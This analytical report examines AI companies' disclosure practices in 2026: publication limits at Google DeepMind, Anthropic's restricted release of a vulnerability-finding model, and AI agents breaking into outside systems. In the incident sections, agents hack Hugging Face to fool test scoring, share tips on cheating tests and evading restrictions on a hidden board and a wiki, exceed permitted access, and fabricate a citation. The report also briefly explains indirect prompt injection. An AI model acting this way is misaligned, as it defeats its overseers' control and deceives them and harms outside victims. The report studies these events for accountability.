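OpenAI had set an example two years earlier with its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). For GPT-2, it had disclosed the number of parameters and described the training data. The GPT-4 report gave test scores and a long account of the model's risks, but omitted the model's size and design, the computing used to train it, and how OpenAI built the dataset. OpenAI cited both competition and safety, the two motives Swire separates. Competition probably explains more of the omissions, because a competitor could save money by knowing how OpenAI trained GPT-4, while a scammer who only wants to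 use the model gains almost nothing from knowing its size.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the 2025 edition, for which the researchers added new questions and assessed some secretive companies for the first time. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business, though IBM is not competing to build the most capable model.

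### What Google DeepMind still publishes

In the same week as the *Financial Times* story, Google DeepMind published a 145-page paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities. The paper warned that such systems could arrive by 2030 and do severe harm, according to Fortune (2025). Google (2025) reported publishing more than 300 papers on AI responsibility and safety by February of that year. Google would not have published these papers if it wanted to hide the risks of AI in general, but a warning about every company's future systems does Google much less harm than a warning about Gemini.

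*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* is better counter-evidence because it concerns Google's own product. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or document, and a model that reads it may treat them as the user's commands. SecurityBrief UK reports that Google DeepMind's security researchers described the problem and a strategy for reducing it. So the laboratory does publish on weaknesses in Gemini, at least when it can also present a defence. A test of its openness would be whether it publishes a weakness it does not know how to fix.

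Google Cloud, another part of Google, has published flaws that its security researchers found and fixed in Vertex AI, the company's platform for building AI systems. The researchers then found similar flaws at another large cloud provider and reported them through its normal disclosure process. The company said it was essential to "normalize the discussion of AI vulnerability research", which is close to Carlini's position.

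In September 2026 Google and Google DeepMind also launched the DeepMind Institute to publish work on how AGI might affect society. Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate* describes the institute's first four essays. In one, the safety researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan suggest limiting how much computation a model can do without leaving reasoning that people can read. In another, Hassabis proposes an American-led standards body that would examine new models up to 30 days before release. These policy proposals are useful, but readers can't learn from them what Google's reviewers have held back.

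The laboratory also continues its scientific work. Its vice-president of research, Pushmeet Kohli, told Shinde (2026), in *AI delivering real-world scientific outcomes*, that nearly three million scientists had used AlphaFold, and described newer models that track cyclones. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, had predicted in 2025 that Google DeepMind would be less ready to release projects as important as AlphaFold. Staff changes may do more than the review process to bring this about, because the company never has to decide whether to publish research that nobody has time to do. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have left. The laboratory had reassigned most of the original authors over the preceding year, some to Gemini and others to scientific projects.

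### Departures and a ban on criticism

The publication rules were probably one of several reasons that researchers left Google DeepMind. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, estimates that in spring 2023 the laboratory hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left, and that by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter rules. But the ratio covers engineers as well as research scientists, and the current and former employees who spoke to Nolan pointed to money, low morale and frustration at falling behind.

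Staff departures also weaken the rules. In the year to August 2026, 60% of the people who left went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. People at leading laboratories often told Albergotti that staff move between companies so quickly that the research might as well be published. Confidentiality agreements limit what recruits can pass on, but they will still remember which approaches failed. The embargo may therefore keep some findings from universities and the public for longer than from Google's main competitors.

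Former employees are also among the few people who could tell the public what the reviewers stopped. In October 2026 it emerged that some of Google DeepMind's British contracts forbade staff to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC about the restriction on 21 October. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had left for the same reason, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024 and wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever". A clause this broad could cover complaints about blocked papers, though neither was complaining about that. It may help explain why so many accounts of the publication rules are anonymous.

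On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Google has removed the lifetime restriction for new recruits but not changed existing contracts. British law already overrides such a clause if a worker reasonably believes it is in the public interest to reveal, for example, a crime or a danger to health and safety. That could protect someone who revealed a dangerous flaw in Gemini, but probably not someone who revealed that Google had blocked a paper because Gemini did worse than GPT-4.

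## Claude Mythos Preview and the flaws it found

Google DeepMind's limits on publishing became public only because scientists complained to a newspaper. Anthropic, a competitor, announced on 7 April 2026 that it was limiting access to a general-purpose model it had trained, Claude Mythos Preview. It thought the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic described this ability publicly but gave the model only to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

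Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

### A capability, a list of flaws and a model

Anthropic made separate decisions about the capability, the flaws and the model. It announced the capability publicly. It reported the flaws to the developers of each affected program and planned to disclose them publicly later. It gave only selected defenders access to the model.

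Announcing the capability was an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms, since attackers and competitors learned that a language model could do this work. Competitors probably gained little, because OpenAI had a comparable model, GPT-5.5, by mid-May and so must have been developing one before the announcement. Defenders had more to gain, because a company that installed updates every few months now had a reason to install them sooner. Anthropic also published its *System Card* (2026) on the day of the announcement, even though most people couldn't use the model. Google had taken three weeks to publish even a short card for a model that was already public.

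Anthropic supported its claim with examples of flaws that developers had already patched. One had remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

Withholding the model mattered more than withholding any single flaw. A report of one flaw helps an attacker only against that program, and only until users install the patch, whereas the model could keep finding new flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to build complete attacks from the flaws it found.

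### Rules for flaws that an AI finds

Anthropic's models produce a list of possible flaws that nobody has checked. Six outside security firms try to reproduce them, judge how serious they are and write reports on the ones they confirm. The reports go privately to the people who maintain the affected open-source project. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company labels these reports as the work of AI, suggests a patch where it can, and tries not to send a project more reports than its maintainers can handle.

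Anthropic initially gave maintainers a 90-day disclosure deadline, as Google's Project Zero did. On 16 November 2026 it announced shorter deadlines for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. The old and new terms below come from Anthropic's policy and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

| | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
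| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Deadline if attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait before asking an outside coordinator to help with an unresponsive maintainer | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and the full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days.

Human checking protects maintainers, because an AI model can produce plausible reports faster than a volunteer can reject them. Anthropic promises in its policy that its reports will generally describe findings that a human researcher has confirmed. Of the 5,087 reports it had sent by 2 November 2026, however, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without the outside firms' check, and Anthropic (2026) warns that these may include false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and Anthropic's own staff may have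 looked at others, but the public figures don't include a count for either group.

When Anthropic can't yet safely describe a flaw, it publishes a cryptographic hash of the details, as Verdult and his colleagues did with their car-key paper. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic releases the details at the end of the disclosure period, anyone can check them against the hash to confirm that Anthropic had already found the flaw when it published the hash. The public list held 7,349 hashes on 2 November.

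The list works somewhat like a registry of clinical trials, because outsiders can count the entries whose text Anthropic never publishes. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a hash stays on the list even if the company withdraws the finding. But a hash proves only that a text existed, not that the flaw was real or serious. The dates on the list are also weak evidence, because Anthropic takes them from its own records and some are earlier than the day it computed the hash. To confirm that a hash existed by a certain date, a sceptic would need a dated copy of the list.

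### Five thousand reports and six hundred fixes

In May, Anthropic wrote that checking, reporting and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the slow step in securing software. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic* give May figures for open-source software, which we can compare with Anthropic's latest.

| | Late May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
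| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. That is still very low, and only partly because some flaws were reported recently. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, 164 days before 2 November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, 967 would have remained unpatched long after the 90-day deadline. The real number may be lower, because Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting them. It could also be higher, since some patches must have gone to newer reports.

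Project Zero got much faster fixes. Its engineer Natalie Silvanovich wrote that volunteer-run projects had fixed every flaw it reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*. Project Zero reports only flaws with a serious, demonstrated effect, whereas Anthropic's reports include minor and unchecked ones. Volume may matter as well. A volunteer can set other work aside for one urgent report, but Anthropic sent each project an average of seven or eight.

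Accounts from maintainers are mixed. VulnCheck, which tracks vulnerabilities, has heard from vendors' security teams and the open-source community that reports are overwhelming them. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that maintainers would "burn out and give up" if deadlines tightened further. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, had a better experience. It joined Glasswing and scanned projects with a later model, Mythos 5, after each project had reviewed a description of the threats it was meant to resist. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that the descriptions made scanning about a fifth cheaper and spared maintainers findings that didn't matter to them. But Apache had received $1.5 million from Anthropic, and a volunteer working alone may have no time to write such a description.

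Most of the flaws Mythos models have found are in the partners' own systems. The partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* adds that this total comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Anthropic's estimate would be too high if the partners who found the most flaws were also the most likely to respond. Anthropic did not say how many of the 129,000 flaws the partners had fixed, a figure that matters more to the partners' customers.

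### Did the claims hold up?

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview soon after the announcement. The opening of its report, which appears in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a step up from earlier leading models in a field that was already improving quickly. In May AISI tried a newer version on two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model must carry out a long attack. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. These tests are good evidence of ability because AISI doesn't sell the model, though a simulated network may lack the staff and defences of a real one.

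By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's candidate flaws and confirmed 94% of them. That rate is high for automated findings, but there are reasons not to apply it to the whole list. Anthropic engaged the firms, it gives priority to the flaws that look most serious, and the 94% includes real flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. A real flaw may also be less serious than Claude first judged. Patches and public advisories are stronger evidence because maintainers gain nothing by overstating Anthropic's results. By November, maintainers or other authorities had issued 733 identifiers for its findings.

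Mythos Preview could find flaws that people and older tools had missed, but opinions differed on whether this justified withholding it. The programmer Simon Willison thought it did, and accepted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the software industry needed time to prepare. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating and pointed out that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests.

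A rival's similar score undermines any suggestion that only Anthropic had to worry about such a model, though it doesn't show that either model was safe to release. Anthropic also stood to gain from the warning. It told the world that its model was unusually powerful, introduced the model to some of the largest technology companies, and planned to charge them once the free credits ran out. But unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, it gave up whatever it could have earned from a general release.

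The warning and the marketing relied on the same evidence, so proof that the model worked can't show which motive came first. The restriction is easier to judge by how much defenders achieved while it lasted.

### How long was the head start?

Anthropic's head start over other leading developers was short. AISI had compared GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview by 13 May, five weeks after the announcement. The newer version of Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 in AISI's tests, so Anthropic may have kept a small lead. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Mythos 5, more widely. It scored modestly higher on cyber tests.

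A company can monitor how people use its model and block dangerous requests, so a competitor's model is not automatically available to attackers. These safeguards don't work for an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and run it themselves. In July 2026 AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber ability. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between early August and early November. These dates are rough, since a model that made an unusually large leap might take longer to match.

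By 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported, and by 2 November they had patched 629. By this measure, defenders used the head start mainly to find flaws, and fixed few of them before others could have had similar tools. The partners may have done much better with their own software. If they patched a browser or an operating system, they protected far more people than the open-source count suggests. We can't tell how many without figures for their fixes.

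Waiting longer would have helped only if maintainers had kept patching, and it would have denied the model to defenders outside the programme. Anthropic instead widened access in stages. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join. According to The Next Web (2026), by August business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest fixes, but could not give the model instructions themselves. Such managed access to a model's results seems a good compromise for defenders who only want to know what is wrong with their own code.

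### Choosing the first defenders

The companies in Glasswing could find flaws in their software in April, while others had to wait. A small hospital software firm faced the same future attackers as Microsoft but had less money and fewer security staff. Anthropic could answer that fixing a widely used operating system also protects hospitals, and that each additional user of the model made a leak or misuse more likely. Those points justify starting with a small group of organisations whose software many others depend on, but they are a weaker case for including one large bank ahead of its competitors.

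At first, partners also had to keep their findings inside the programme. Financial regulators had complained privately that this excluded most of them, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Anthropic changed the terms in May, and Quartz (2026) reports that partners could then share findings and tools with regulators, open-source maintainers or the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure. The original rule had reduced the benefit of the head start, because a partner that learned how to find a type of flaw couldn't readily teach anyone else.

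In October Anthropic replaced the programme with three levels of access. Most companies' security teams can apply for the first, which covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software. The second also covers simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test, but individual researchers can't apply for it. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for organisations that test systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews those applicants together with the US government, so a foreign grid operator may need American approval.

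Anthropic tested these restrictions with Claude Opus 5.5 by making 50 attempts at simulated cyber operations. The safeguards blocked every attempt by an ordinary user. At the first level of access, they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. At the second level, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. An impostor who got second-level access would therefore have most of the model's ability to attack, so the restrictions' effectiveness depends heavily on how well Anthropic checks applicants. Anthropic has not published how many applicants it refuses.

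Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be best placed to do such work. It could still make bad choices, but it wouldn't be selecting its own customers.

### Deadlines when many people have the same tools

A 90-day wait was fairly safe at the rediscovery rates that the 2017 studies estimated, about 6 to 20% a year. Anthropic now says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicate reports of flaws as in 2023. But people may be sending Google many more reports of every kind, so the chance that any given flaw is rediscovered may have risen by less than that.

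Suppose AI makes rediscovery ten times as fast as the old estimate of 15% a year. The chance that somebody else finds a given flaw within t days is then 1 − 0.85^(10t/365). For a 90-day wait, the chance rises from about 4% at the old rate to 33%, and for a 30-day wait, from about 1% to 13%. Many of the other finders would be honest, though.

Project Zero reached the same conclusion as Anthropic three days earlier. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) explains that Project Zero will now publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, with or without a patch. The deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Project Zero has also ended its grace period and the 30 days it used to wait after a patch. It says attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the wait gave users a false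 sense of secrecy.

Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch, although its researchers accept much of this argument. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls the patch itself a roadmap to the flaw. The extra month may protect users from attackers without a capable model, but there will be fewer such attackers each year.

Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its disclosure deadline. Anthropic sets shorter deadlines for serious flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, Project Zero objects that severity affects how much damage attackers can do with a flaw, but not how likely they are to find it. Project Zero has the better argument about risk, because a serious flaw makes it more dangerous both to wait and to publish without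 a patch. But Anthropic's rule has a practical advantage, since it shows an overworked maintainer which report to deal with first.

A shorter deadline helps only if people fix flaws sooner. If a maintainer misses a 30-day deadline, publication raises the chance that someone else knows about the flaw from 13% to near certainty. Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose users in this way, and that some vendors might stop trying to meet the deadline. Project Zero phased in its change partly to give them time. Its reports to volunteers suggest that 30 days is feasible for a few important flaws, but Anthropic's figures suggest that it may not be feasible for thousands.

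In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on high- and critical-severity flaws that had passed the old deadline. This was probably wise, since publishing hundreds of unpatched flaws at once could have done a lot of damage. But maintainers may now expect another extension.

Neither company's deadline starts until it reports a flaw, and Anthropic still has about 33,000 candidates that it hasn't reported. At its average pace since May, about 21 reports a day, it would need more than four years to report them all. Many will turn out to be false alarms or duplicates, but VulnCheck expects other people to find many of the real ones in the meantime. Other developers may be holding some of them too. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets the company's rules for reporting flaws in other people's software. Comparing hashes wouldn't reveal the overlap between developers'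 findings, because two descriptions of the same flaw produce different hashes.

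## How AI companies reported their agents' break-ins in 2026

Anthropic and Google's Project Zero set deadlines for disclosing flaws in other people's software. In 2026 AI companies also had to decide when to disclose that their own agents had got into outsiders' computers or websites. Agents are AI models that use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks on their own. In the best-documented cases, the break-ins happened during internal training or tests. Such an incident is an adverse finding because it shows that the developer can't fully control its model. The developer often holds the only records that would let anyone trace the break-in to its model, so a victim who isn't told may spend weeks looking for a human intruder.

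### From the event to the announcement

The table covers six incidents. A range in the last column allows for every possible day in the month.

| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Developer told victim | Public learned | First to speak | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from the victim, 21 July from OpenAI | Hugging Face | 5 days, or 10 to OpenAI's statement |
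| OpenAI, German wiki | From May | Weeks before 4 September | Unknown | 4 September | Outside researchers, through Reuters | 96–126 days |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | June | Unknown | 10 September | Unknown | Unknown | 72–101 days to tell the government |
| Anthropic | From April | Unknown, probably late July | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic | 91–120 days |
| Meta | August or earlier | Unknown | Unknown | By mid-September | Unknown | Unknown |
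| Google | May | Unknown | Unknown | September | The press | 93–152 days |

The Hugging Face case has the shortest delay, mostly because the victim disclosed the break-in itself. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it didn't yet know whose. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and staff connected the company's own agents to the attack on 20 July. They told Hugging Face that day and the public the day after. OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done for nearly all of the ten days before it told Hugging Face, though Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* makes them sound like ten days of silence.

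OpenAI had warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using an unapproved message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, another alert led staff to discover agents misbehaving in a test of hacking ability, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal server and took it offline. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

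Anthropic also seems to have been slow to notice its agents' break-ins and fairly quick to report them. It found them by auditing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's July incident became public, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*. If it knew nothing before OpenAI's statement of 21 July, it took at most nine days to search for cases and announce the results. By then the earliest breach was at least three months old. A monitoring tool did alert OpenAI on 19 July to an attack on its own systems, though not to the one on Hugging Face, so The Next Web is a little too harsh in saying that neither company has ever caught a breakout by automated detection.

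Too few dates are available to judge Meta and Google in the same way. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after they happened. Google confirmed its May incident only after a press report in September, which looks worse than Anthropic's voluntary announcement, but the delay is much easier to excuse if Google discovered the incident in late August than if it had known since May.

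### Why OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki

The German wiki incident is the clearest case of a developer knowing about an incident and not disclosing it. In late August, two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, were searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agents. On DseWiki, a largely dormant site for German-speaking programmers, they found more than 15,000 edits by agents exchanging tips on how to cheat in tests and get around restrictions. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from the Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI uses. This evidence was circumstantial, but OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it on 4 September.

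*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but this denial covers only the lawyers. It did not say when it had learned of the activity. The researchers noticed that the edits stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI opened the site, so someone at the company had probably found the agents and shut them down.

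OpenAI later said it had stayed silent because the activity didn't amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The first reason is partly persuasive, because anyone is allowed to edit a wiki. However, DseWiki's moderators started deleting the agents' pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround for the others. OpenAI could have told the moderators what was going on.

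The second reason is weaker. Doctors want to hear about every heart attack a drug causes, not just the first, because they need the count to know how common the problem is. The wiki also resembled the July attack, in which agents again coordinated through a hidden message board, so it would have interested anyone trying to understand that attack. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask about similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer.

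OpenAI also pointed out that the industry had no standard for disclosing incidents like this. It said it was "past time" to define one, Gizmodo reported. The Next Web objects that OpenAI had just launched Astra with a warning that the model sometimes tries to evade human oversight. OpenAI published the general risk but withheld an actual example, which would have embarrassed it during the Hugging Face affair.

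Grouping findings together was a more ordinary reason for delay. OpenAI admitted that it had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report, or had put them in the system card for a new model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Waiting is reasonable for minor oddities inside a laboratory, but less so when the agents have affected somebody else's website.

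Companies can also argue that early reports are often wrong. OpenAI (2026) first said its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. Outside investigators later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. A week after its first statement, OpenAI also disclosed that the agents had used accounts on four other services. But the incomplete statement did no obvious harm. Hugging Face's users learned from it who was responsible, and OpenAI labelled its findings preliminary and updated the same page as it learned more.

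### A voluntary timetable

On 16 September OpenAI published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six new reports. (Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits.) Any employee can now flag a case, and the safety teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* lists three tracks:

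- OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days.
- It aims to publish cases that need a minor investigation within twelve.
- Complex cases, including those where it may have to notify an outsider, have no fixed timetable.

The Hugging Face attack would have gone on the last track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). So the framework sets a date for cases like a model hiding a small mistake, but not for break-ins. OpenAI could still announce a serious case at once and investigate afterwards, as it did in July, but it hasn't promised to.

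The first six reports show how long cases had been waiting to be published. In one, from October 2025, a model couldn't find a source for its answer, so it uploaded a file to the internet and cited that. The public learned of this about eleven months later. OpenAI fairly warns that the reports don't indicate how often its models misbehave, so outsiders can't work out a rate.

OpenAI still chooses which cases to publish. According to the Business Times, the company has acknowledged some incidents only after third parties reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of shared software. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure has limits and that legislators should expand existing laws to cover these events.

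### What outside investigators saw

OpenAI published much more about the Hugging Face attack than about the wiki. Its staff described the attack at a security conference on 5 August, and on 26 August it released a 37-page report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it less technical than the one Hugging Face had released in July. OpenAI's report contained no code, and it left out the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents and the agents' messages that its staff had shown at the conference. OpenAI may have withheld the code out of caution, although Hugging Face had already published some of its own. OpenAI also didn't name one of the other affected services, perhaps at that service's request.

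The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, published a separate 91-page analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators had agreed to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the hidden message board. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July.

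They couldn't run the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either, and they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreement excluded several important questions:

- whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern of similar incidents
- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked
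- the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July

Excluding a broader pattern looks worse in hindsight because the public learned about the German wiki nine days after the report came out.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the analysis apart from the general terms of the engagement. Wijk and colleagues say they marked every place where OpenAI removed something important to their conclusions. One marked removal concerned how the main model was trained and used, which OpenAI treated as intellectual property. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They needed this access because there was too much to read themselves, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They acknowledge that they can't rule out that it misled them.

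Critics thought these terms made real independence impossible. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the work to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage. The comparison is partly unfair, because OpenAI says it locked the main model away and did not delete it, so the company could still let someone examine the model. David Krueger of the University of Montreal objected more generally that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for access. He wants dozens of investigators who don't depend on the company in this way and who get as much time and access as they need.

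METR has published a list of what a thorough investigation requires. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. In the Hugging Face case, investigators got interviews and most of the records. Companies might resist providing the rest to protect trade secrets, but Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that investigators get access to nuclear plants and aircraft systems even though their owners also care about intellectual property.

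Even limited access was useful, because without it the public would probably have kept believing OpenAI's first explanation of why the agents attacked. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent. There seems to be no comparable outside study of the Anthropic, Meta or Google incidents.

### Legal duties to report

Several laws require companies to report certain incidents, though New York's had not taken effect when these events happened.

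| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53, urgent cases | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable public safety authority | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident, defined much as in California | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that it happened |
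| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| American securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | The public, through a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission | 4 business days after the company judges it material |

California's law may not cover the Hugging Face attack. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a critical safety incident as model behaviour that causes or seriously risks death, injury or loss of control. But late amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, and nobody is known to have been hurt at Hugging Face. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives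 its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the July agents did that. Johnston thinks the American transparency laws passed so far don't cover these events.

Even if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report the Hugging Face attack, two weeks after the company disclosed it publicly. The deadline would have mattered more for the wiki, which OpenAI had known about for weeks. The fine can reach $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025), after legislators cut the maximum from $10 million. For comparison, the outside investigators used $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in six days.

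European law has a wider reach. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a code of practice that OpenAI signed sets the deadlines. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. (Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.) The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents fits none of these categories neatly. OpenAI still sent the European Commission a report about it. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but wouldn't say when the report had arrived. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI had answered the Europeans while stonewalling Congress.

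Reports under these AI laws go to officials, who may keep them private. California exempts these reports from its public records law, according to a summary by the California Legislature. A company could therefore meet its deadline without the victim or the public hearing anything. The same amendments dropped a duty to publish risk assessments for models that developers use only internally, such as the main model in the July attack. Developers now send the state a confidential summary instead.

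SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents can report their employer if they reasonably believe it is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. They can go to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to act, and they have no deadline because reporting is optional. The law doesn't cover contractors or protect leaks to newspapers, so it would have been little help to the employees who spoke to Reuters about the wiki. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, according to the law firm O'Melveny, so Von Arx and Slade Byrd could have done so.

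The securities rule applies to Meta and to Google's parent company, Alphabet, because they are publicly traded. OpenAI and Anthropic were private when their agents' break-ins happened. The rule was written for companies that get hacked, and it covers threats to a company's own systems and data. It may not cover an agent that damages somebody else's computers, unless the resulting lawsuits or lost customers are serious enough for investors to need to know. Few single incidents would be that serious for companies as large as Meta and Alphabet.

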